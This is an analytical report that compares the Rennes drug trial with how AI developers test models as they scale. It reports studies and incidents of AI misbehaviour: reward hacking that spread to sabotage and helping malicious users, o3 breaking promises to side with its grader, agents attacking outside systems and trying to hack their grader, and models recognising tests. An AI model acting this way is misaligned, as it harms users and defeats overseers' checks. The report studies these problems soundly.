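Companies complain about the new rules mainly because of time and cost. At the 2018 forum, delegates said that tests of a drug's effects are slow and expensive to develop and do not always work. Some added that laboratories often analyse these tests only after a trial has ended. Joop van Gerven, who chaired the Dutch central committee on research in people, replied that such limits often call for more caution, especially with new targets or high-risk drugs. His argument is the better one for a case like Rennes, where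 the missing results concerned the drug's intended effect.

Delegates also generally felt that repeated-dose cohorts need no sentinel if earlier volunteers have taken the same doses once. That exception would have covered the 50 mg cohort, because earlier volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg. The British regulator also lets sponsors omit sentinels if they give a suitable justification.

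Sponsors may also look for the most lenient regulator. Of 66 people who answered a poll at the forum, 89% said that applicants shop around for the country with the lowest perceived hurdles. Saving time was by far the most common reason. A sponsor that is refused an exception in one country may therefore get it in another.

Most of the available evidence on how trials have changed dates from 2018, only months after the rules took effect. Breithaupt-Grögler and colleagues report a trend towards lower maximum doses in healthy volunteers, the change that would have mattered most in Rennes, but give no figures. The British regulator saw no noticeable effect on applications or approvals. In a survey of people who worked on early trials, 68% of the 125 who replied reported little or no change to their stopping rules. Many may already have been cautious, or the guideline may have changed little in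 practice.

Applications also still had some of the weaknesses seen in Rennes. The French agency often found poorly defined stopping rules, too little time to review data between cohorts, and dose increases based on drug levels alone, though it caught these problems before the trials began. The agency took 71 to 80 days to decide on an application in 2017 but cut this to about 41 days from May 2018, so closer scrutiny need not keep slowing approvals.

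The delays may come later in a trial instead. Schultz-Heienbrok and colleagues complain that sponsors often need a substantial amendment before starting each new part, which slows development. They propose that sponsors define the limits and decision rules in the original protocol, so that a team staying within them can move on without fresh approval. This could work well if the limits are tight. The Rennes protocol, by contrast, left the repeated doses open.

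None of this evidence shows whether volunteers are now safer. Deaths in these trials were already so rare that even a large sample may include none. No one died among the 11,028 volunteers in the Pfizer analysis, but that result could not rule out a risk of death of one in 3,700.

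## Testing whether AI models change abruptly as they are scaled

Developers make AI models more capable partly by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. If they test each model before training the next, they are assuming, as Bial did, that results at one level are a guide to the next. This assumption is reasonable for averages. Training error falls along a smooth curve, and the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete has grown fairly regularly since 2019. The assumption is much riskier for a single ability or behavior, which can go from absent to common between two tests.

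### Scaling laws

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The more probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the lower the loss. As developers increase training compute (the number of calculations in training), loss falls along a curve known as a scaling law. A common form is

loss = E + A ÷ Cᵇ

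C is compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate A and b from small models. The exponent b is usually small. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute removes only 11% of the avoidable loss, and a thousand times removes 29%.

These curves can be accurate over a wide range of compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

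But loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which is unrelated to any given skill. A model could become much better at writing malicious software while its overall loss barely changed.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models would not be enough to predict such abilities. On a typical graph, scores stay at the level of random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples of emergent abilities.

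In the best-known reply, from 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of score, as the survey recounts. For example, if models must add two long numbers and get a point only when every digit is right, a model that gets four out of five digits right scores zero, just like a model that guesses. If researchers instead measure the probability each model gives to each correct digit, the same models may improve steadily.

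This reply explains much, but probably not everything. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. The survey may overrepresent jumps because its papers came from a Google Scholar search for "emergent abilities", a phrase that researchers who find a smooth curve have less reason to use.

The smooth score is also hard to defend as the true one. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is like the Celsius scale, where every degree represents the same amount. Stretching or squeezing the scale can turn a jump into a gentle slope, or the reverse. It is more useful to ask whether someone could have forecast the larger model's results from the smaller models' results alone.

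### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same chance p of getting each one right. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. The table shows this chance for tasks of three lengths.

| Chance of success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | nearly 0% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.97 | 86% | 54% | 5% |
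| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A modest-looking rise in p from 0.80 to 0.97 takes the model from almost certain failure on the 20-step task to success more than half the time. The loss on each step, −ln p, falls from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.03 over the first three rows, and the chance of completing all 20 steps is e^(−20 × loss). The same improvement can therefore appear as a gradual fall in loss and a sudden rise in completed tasks, as with the steep dose-response curves that might explain the Rennes results.

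Now suppose the 20 steps make up a break-in to a hospital's computer network. An attack that fails at the twelfth step may do no harm, while a complete one could shut the hospital down. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore right for measuring the danger to patients, and the rise from 1% to 54% is real. Schaeffer's argument doesn't reduce that danger, but evaluators can use it to anticipate the danger by scoring each step, which can reveal progress long before the first complete attack.

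An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts are easy to repeat and independent, a model that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed about ten times in a thousand attempts. A small test would probably miss this, since six runs of the task would all fail 94% of the time. The ability would therefore be dangerous well before a graph of test results showed a jump.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and final, but a capable model can notice a mistake and fix it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the evaluation organisation METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes much of the recent progress on long tasks to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes. If a model that gets each step right 90% of the time learns to repair half its errors, its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 36%. One new skill could therefore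 improve performance on many long tasks at once, and evaluators who scored only the first attempt at each step would miss it.

Step-by-step scoring also needs a list of steps. Listing them is easy for addition, but there are many ways into a computer network, and a stronger model may find one the evaluators did not think of.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the test accuracy of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained a series of much smaller models, using about 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones. From these they predicted the larger models' loss on each task, then used that loss to predict accuracy. The predictions were within 2 percentage points of the real scores on four multiple-choice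 tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points.

Results over a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed earlier data and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. In the rest, it jumped, fell, or followed no clear trend. Scoring the tasks differently might show smooth change in some of these cases, but a developer has to choose the score before training the larger model, when nobody knows which one will change smoothly.

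A forecasting error of a few percentage points matters little on a multiple-choice test, but it grows quickly on a long task. If a forecast puts the chance of success at each step at 97%, and the true figure could be from 95% to 99%, the chance of completing 20 steps could be from 36% to 82%.

Forecasts within a single training run look better. Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader or another model scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al., 2026) studied 13 models and 10 training algorithms, and found that the most important part of the change in a model's parameters follows a nearly straight line throughout this training. Extending the line from a short early stretch kept more than 96%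 of the reasoning performance of a full run and sped up training by as much as 2.5 times.

This is some of the best evidence for smooth change, although it covers reasoning performance in the same model, not unwanted behaviour in a larger one. Behaviour can also switch abruptly while parameters move in a straight line, just as a bath that fills steadily can suddenly overflow.

### When behaviour changes instead of ability

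A model that can sabotage a project may never do so. Whether it does depends on the inclinations it acquired in training, which can change without any change in ability. Developers also deliberately train for ability and measure it closely, whereas most harmful habits are side effects that they may not be looking for.

In very small systems, such changes can be abrupt. An agent learning to move around a simulated grid may keep to one simple strategy for a long time, then switch quickly to a more complex one that earns a higher reward. These systems are much simpler than a modern language model, so they show only that training can produce abrupt changes.

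Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research found something similar in a large language model. They gave the model information about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage the code for the researchers' paper. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad behavior to many others emergent misalignment.

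Anthropic reported that all its measures of misalignment rose sharply at the point in training where the model learned to cheat. An evaluator could therefore have tracked the rate of cheating as a marker, but it would have given little or no advance warning. The result suggests that learning one bad habit can bring on others all at once, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to discover. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations then made the model behave well in similar conversations, but some of the misalignment remained in agentic tasks, so evaluators who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

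### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

Other habits seem to grow more gradually. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during one reinforcement learning run before any safety training, to find out how far the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would reward. This is hard to observe directly because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

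The team therefore created a conflict by training two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies a task they could complete only by using a tool they had promised a supervisor not to use.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
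|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew almost fivefold, but two versions are too few to tell whether it grew steadily or jumped. The team's tests of coding style cover more versions. In one example, according to the documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and users preferred another. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training, which suggests gradual change, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

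The blog post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* reports that models trained to cheat also sided with the grader more often. On one coding-style test, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but rose far less in Kimi K2.5.

Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking, perhaps because the amount and variety of training matter. In December 2026 the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a course, but the code and results are public, so anyone can check them.

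Reward-seeking could also cause an abrupt change without any further training. The later o3 version broke its promise only 9% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only that result would have judged it fairly honest. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may behave differently when nobody is grading it. A change in the model's circumstances would then trigger the abrupt change, and testing a series of larger models under the same grader would not reveal it.

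### Why a trait can spread slowly and then quickly

A mathematical theory of how traits spread might let developers predict these changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) proposes a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. According to this framework, more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an analysis of a much simpler toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. That model has a boundary beyond which reward-seeking dominates by the end of training, and enough variety crosses it however unlikely reward-seeking was at the start. If real models have such a boundary, Olmo 3 may be on the safe side of it, though nobody has shown this.

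A related approach borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts. Selection makes a trait more common if it goes with success, and transmission covers changes in the trait itself as it passes on. For a trait that a model's responses either have or lack, selection alone gives roughly

change per round of training = s × p × (1 − p)

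Here p is the share of responses with the trait, and s is the advantage in reward from the trait. When p is close to zero, the change is also close to zero, even if s is large. The change is largest when half the responses have the trait.

Suppose that one response in 10,000 has the trait at first and that s is 0.1. The trait then takes about 48 rounds to reach 1% of responses, another 25 to reach 10%, and only 44 more to reach 90%. Although the pressure stays constant, a developer who sampled 50 responses at round 40 and again at round 120 would probably find the trait in none of the first sample and nearly all of the second.

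These numbers are invented, and real training is messier. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers tested the Price equation on a model learning to solve school maths problems. They tracked features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity. To isolate selection, they trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features. Over 20 updates, features that went with correct answers at the start tended to become more common, and those that went with wrong answers tended to become rarer.

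The correlation indicated the direction of change, but the size and timing varied by feature. It can therefore help a developer decide which traits to watch, but it is less useful for deciding how much further it is safe to train, because that depends on when a trait will become common. The features also levelled off early while the model's accuracy kept rising, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to the traits.

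For a related reason, Apollo Research now puts more effort into studying how trends in training shape behaviour. It wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* that evaluations of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". One clean evaluation is indeed weak evidence about a larger model, but the claim goes a little too far, because evaluations of several generations reveal a trend.

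### METR's time horizons

The strongest evidence for regular progress comes from METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. For each AI model, METR fits a curve to the chance of success against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model usually works much faster.

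METR's original paper found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, estimated that the doubling time had since fallen to about 3.6 months. The time horizon of the best public models had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

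A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase in a year, so progress can look like a series of jumps to anyone who checks annually. But it is regular enough to allow forecasts. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave 24 hours as her best guess for the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Yet the November figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess, though the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the February estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so some of the apparent leap may have been noise.

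The trend is also more robust than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal multiples of task length do not represent equal amounts of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. With only a small improvement in ability, a model could cross the 2 to 30 minute range very quickly,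 which would look like a leap on the graph.

The growth rate can change too. A forecaster who relied on the old seven-month doubling time would expect growth of 3.3 times in a year, a third of what the new doubling time implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR estimated in a separate report that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He reports that METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. If so, past growth may be a poor guide to future growth, even if no single step is abrupt.

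### What the trend hides

A model's average success rate can rise smoothly even if its performance on individual tasks changes abruptly. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how GPT-5, a 2025 model, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but that figure did not show which tasks it could do. If models switch from always failing to always succeeding on each task at a different time, the average rises smoothly, just as the share of volunteers harmed can rise smoothly with dose when each person has a sharp limit. In a set of 228 equally weighted tasks, a switch in any one of them moves the average success rate by less than half a percentage point.

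A model that fails every run of a task might still succeed sometimes. METR normally runs each task six times, and six failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%. The same limit applies to the rate of serious harm at 20 mg in the Rennes trial, where none of the six volunteers on that dose was seriously harmed.

The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A dangerous ability in biology or persuasion could be years ahead of or behind the software trend. Epoch AI, a research group, found recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

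METR's attempts to measure such work show how much the result depends on the pass mark. In November it asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. A count of useful designs would have shown no change over that year, and might show a sudden change in the next.

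## Setting AI scaling steps when a threshold may be sudden

A developer that cannot predict when a dangerous ability will appear can still limit how much a model grows between tests. In 2023 and 2024, three leading AI companies planned to test their models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had grown by a fixed multiple. This limits how far a model can pass a dangerous level before anyone tests it. But the developer gets no warning before the model reaches that level, and a model can become much more capable while its measured effective compute hardly grows.

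### Testing at every fourfold increase

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its Claude models for dangerous abilities "after every 4x jump in effective compute", including during training. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Effective compute includes gains in efficiency, so a model trained on the same amount of compute with a method four times as efficient counts as a fourfold increase.

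Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. If a model reached the warning level before the matching security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would immediately restrict access to its weights (its trained parameters), and executives would decide whether to delete them. As written, this policy was much stricter than the rule in Rennes, which never required staff to stop giving out capsules.

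Other companies chose different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. The range from two to six suggests that nobody had a firm basis for choosing the number. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

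Anthropic's three-month interval lasted about a year. In a review of that year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it try several times. It then extended the interval to six months. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), teams had to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones under the shorter interval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the compute trigger and required full testing after an improvement of "4x or more in Effective Compute" or six months of later enhancements.

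Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect in July has no compute trigger. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report "every 3-6 months". It will also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it will publish one within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic can therefore respond to a worrying result even when compute has not reached a set level, but outsiders cannot easily tell when an analysis is overdue.

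### What a fixed multiple can and cannot do

Suppose a developer wants to raise effective compute 100-fold, and a dangerous ability appears at an unknown point along the way. With fourfold steps, the developer tests the model at 4, 16, 64 and 100 times the starting level. If the ability appears just above 16 times, the next test is at 64, when the model has almost four times the compute the ability needed.

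The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one test falls between the first, weaker signs of the ability and the dangerous level. It assumes that these signs begin at two thirds of the dangerous level, and that the dangerous level is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale.

| Scaling increment | Tests needed to reach 100-fold | Largest possible overshoot | Chance that a test catches the weaker signs |
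|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 3 | almost 6 times | 23% |
| 4 times | 4 | almost 4 times | 29% |
| 2 times | 7 | almost 2 times | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 12 | almost 1.5 times | 100% |

Small steps therefore reduce the overshoot and make a test more likely to land in a narrow warning zone. But if the ability arrives with no weaker signs first, the last column is zero in every row. Twelve clean tests would then be no better a guide to the result of the thirteenth than four would be to the result of the fifth.

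In its 2023 plan, Anthropic aimed to guard against overshoot by setting its tests to give a positive result at one sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. A model just below that level at one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, which would take it to two thirds of the dangerous level. Training could continue during the tests because the model could still grow by half before reaching the dangerous level.

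This works only if the safety buffer is larger than the step. If the tests gave a positive result at half the dangerous level, a fourfold step from just below that point could take the model to nearly twice the dangerous level before anyone noticed. If the threshold is truly sudden, there is no buffer, because no milder form of the danger appears first for the tests to detect.

Anthropic never established that its buffer was sixfold. It conceded that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to show this, but saw little risk as long as "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". It dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature for a precise one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limits of its safety case that relevant abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale". The later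 warning is the better guide because the evidence on whether individual abilities and habits change suddenly is mixed.

### Growth that training compute does not record

If a developer counted only raw compute, the real step could grow without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise threefold, so effective compute rises ninefold. If this takes a year, raw compute rises fourfold in about 15 months. Algorithmic efficiency also rises fourfold in that time, so a step that the developer records as fourfold is a sixteenfold increase in effective compute.

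In the same example, doubling the rate of progress produces an 81-fold rise instead of a ninefold one. If better algorithms supplied all the extra growth, a step that looked fourfold in raw compute would be 256-fold in effective compute.

Calendar intervals have a related weakness.

| Growth in effective compute | Time needed to grow fourfold | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold a year | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
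| 81-fold a year | 3.8 months | 9-fold |

When progress speeds up, a trigger based on effective compute keeps the steps between tests the same size by making tests more frequent, while a calendar trigger keeps the testing workload the same and lets the steps grow. Anthropic's present interval of three to six months is therefore less protective when AI does much of the research and progress accelerates, which is the situation that worries the company most. The separate analyses of much riskier models should partly make up for this.

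Effective compute also misses part of the growth. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It had no good way to measure the effect of reinforcement learning and other later improvements, so it counted months instead. Yet those improvements can be cheap. The 2023 policy treated a model as dangerous if extra work costing less than 1% of its training could make it dangerous, and that work would appear in a compute log as a step of about 1.01 times.

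Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this hidden growth in open models, whose weights anyone can download. When Ivanov held constant the pretrained models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the finished reasoning models still improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that about half the progress came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models or would hold if a cap on pretraining led developers to work more on the later stages.

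Using more compute at run time, when people use the model, can also increase what it can do. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of attempts and a checker can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success rises to 64% with 20 independent attempts and to over 99% with 100, with no change in training compute. A test with one attempt per task would therefore understate what someone with a large budget could do with the model.

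### Proposals to limit the pace

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies agree on a different unit, perplexity, for comparing models and informing safety standards, and published some of OpenAI's figures. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

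Perplexity has an advantage over raw compute as a measure because it also reflects better algorithms, which lower it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who prefers it for this reason. But Ivanov's result implies that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, describes the proposal as a set of common limits, with further scaling conditional on tests of safety and control. He objects that a perplexity score depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Companies could largely fix that by testing every model on the same hidden text and calculating perplexity per character. It is harder to answer his other objection, that perplexity does not show what a model will do with access to real computer systems. Perplexity is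 more like the level of a drug in a trial volunteer's blood than like a symptom.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in September for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", mainly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent this process from running entirely by itself, though he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

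Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which staff may use the new model for safety and security work. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

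Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per model generation absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more model generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Even the longest proposed legal wait would add only about 18 months.

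A wait also limits how often a step can happen, but not how large it is. A company could obey a 90-day rule and still make each model sixteen times the size of the last. Amodei's outline addresses step size separately, with capability thresholds that would block a model unless its safety and security had improved to match. Those thresholds would probably matter more than the wait, but they are the hardest part to define. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 2026), Leicht complained about pacing in general that "no one knows what that means". Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

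### Stopping at what the purpose needs, and slowing down near a threshold

Anthropic modelled its original safety levels loosely on US rules for handling dangerous biological materials, not on drug trials. The comparisons with Rennes below are this report's inferences from the trial's records and the AI companies' documents, not published findings.

The most valuable precaution in Rennes would have been to stop raising the dose at about 5 mg a day, when the drug had blocked nearly all of the enzyme FAAH. This precaution is hard to apply to general-purpose models because a more capable model is nearly always more useful to somebody, whereas a higher dose could block little more of the enzyme. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's commitment to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, but this is a weak limit for the same reason.

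The precaution fits better when applied to one ability at a time. A model that writes software for banks does not need to know how to grow a virus, so its developer could leave that material out of the training data. A company that only needs to sort customer complaints could stop at a small model. Neither measure would contain a danger that comes from general reasoning, which the bank's model needs.

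Smaller steps near the top of the range are much easier to apply to AI scaling, and Anthropic had already provided for them. In 2023 the company suggested that riskier models might need tests at every doubling. Under its 2025 policy, an executive could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold.

Smaller steps in the upper part of the range need not add many tests. Two fourfold steps followed by five 1.5-fold steps take a developer past 100-fold growth in seven tests, the same number as doubling each time. The largest possible overshoot in the upper part of the range falls from almost 2 times the threshold to almost 1.5 times.

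It is hard to know where the top begins. Bial had a landmark that did not depend on anyone falling ill, which was the dose at which the drug's useful effect levelled off. AI developers mostly rely on their warning tests, which don't help if the threshold is sudden. A reasonable substitute landmark would be the strongest model that large numbers of people have used for several months without serious harm. Developers have no such record beyond that level, so they should take small steps there even if every test is clean.

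### Finishing the tests before the next step

In Rennes, the team chose the 50 mg dose without data on drug levels in the 20 mg cohort. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it starts to train or use a larger model before analysing the previous one.

Releasing a model to the public is only one such step. Before release, a company may already be using the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. Anthropic counts heavily used internal systems among the most likely sources of serious harm from misaligned AI, because they could influence how the next model is trained and how staff judge its safety. Yet the policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis, starting only when it determines that an internal model is much riskier, and staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review process before internal use. Amodei's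 proposed law would go further by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, as Parekh reports.

The 14-day wait is only a partial solution because the pledge sets a number of days, not a result that the tests must reach. The revised European rules for drug trials are better on this point, since the next cohort waits for the previous cohort's results, however long they take. A developer could combine the two by waiting a minimum period for slow problems to emerge and delaying the next step until the tests are complete.

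A minimum observation period matters because some harms take time to appear. The volunteers in Rennes seemed well for four days. An agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) may likewise behave well for the first hour of a project and badly on the third day, which a one-hour test would miss.

### Measuring the mechanism

Bial's team mostly waited for volunteers to report symptoms. The equivalent in AI is to count harmful outputs and ignore what produces them. Developers can look for earlier signs of danger by scoring each stage of a dangerous task, tracking whether a model tailors its answers to its grader, or examining the model's internal activity. Anthropic plans to examine internal activity as part of its alignment assessments once AI can largely automate research.

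This precaution transfers well to AI scaling, but a developer who tracks one known bad behavior can miss a different one. In Rennes, even a perfect FAAH test could not have detected the injury, since the harm probably came from other proteins. Broad measurements, such as comparing many internal features between two models, are more likely to reveal a change that nobody predicted.

### First users and first incidents

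European rules now require one person to take a new dose before the rest of the cohort. AI companies can easily do the same by giving a model to a few vetted users first. At the end of November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

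AI developers can also run far more tests than Bial could. Ruling out a 1% risk at 95% confidence requires 299 people in a drug trial but only 299 runs of a model, which may take an afternoon. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, about 30,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Bial was limited to six volunteers per dose, while the number of runs per task is limited mostly by budget. The runs do need to resemble real use, because repeating the wrong test 30,000 times provides very little evidence about the risk.

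However, having few users does not guarantee little harm, because a single customer or test is enough to start a cyberattack by AI agents. Amodei describes a 2026 incident, known by the names of OpenAI and Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so it would not have been serious under a rule that counts only injuries or large losses. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have done catastrophic damage, and that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. He is right to judge the event by what the agents tried to do. In a drug trial, the severity of a symptom is a fair guide to the danger, but an AI's attempt may fail only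 because the model is still too weak.

Companies therefore need to define in advance what counts as a serious event, including attempts that fail. An unprompted attack on an outside system, or an attempt to tamper with the developer's own tests, is rare and serious enough to justify stopping until someone understands it. Companies cannot stop for every lie or broken instruction, since models produce these daily.

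A halt can also work better in AI scaling than it did in Rennes. When the man fell ill, the other volunteers had already taken five doses, which nobody could undo. A developer can switch off every copy of a model that it still controls, but not the copies other people run from stolen or published weights. This is a good reason to delay publishing the weights until long after the model's first use.

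### Where the comparison breaks down

AI scaling has no agreed equivalent of a drug dose. A milligram of BIA 10-2474 was the same in every capsule, but compute, effective compute, perplexity and months of work each measure something different, and none captures everything that makes a model more capable. A fourfold step in compute is therefore not necessarily more reckless than the trial's 2.5-fold step from 20 to 50 mg.

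AI harms have no common unit either. Doctors broadly agree that a coma is worse than a headache. AI developers have to compare a slightly higher chance of a biological attack with a slightly worse tendency to deceive, and reasonable people disagree about both the probabilities and the stakes.

A second difference is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas BIA 10-2474 acted the same way whether or not anyone was measuring it. In 2023, Anthropic anticipated that a future misaligned model might hide its abilities in some tests. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Smaller steps do not solve this, because such a model would pass the extra tests too. Monitoring during ordinary use is better protection, because the model will find it harder to tell when someone is watching.

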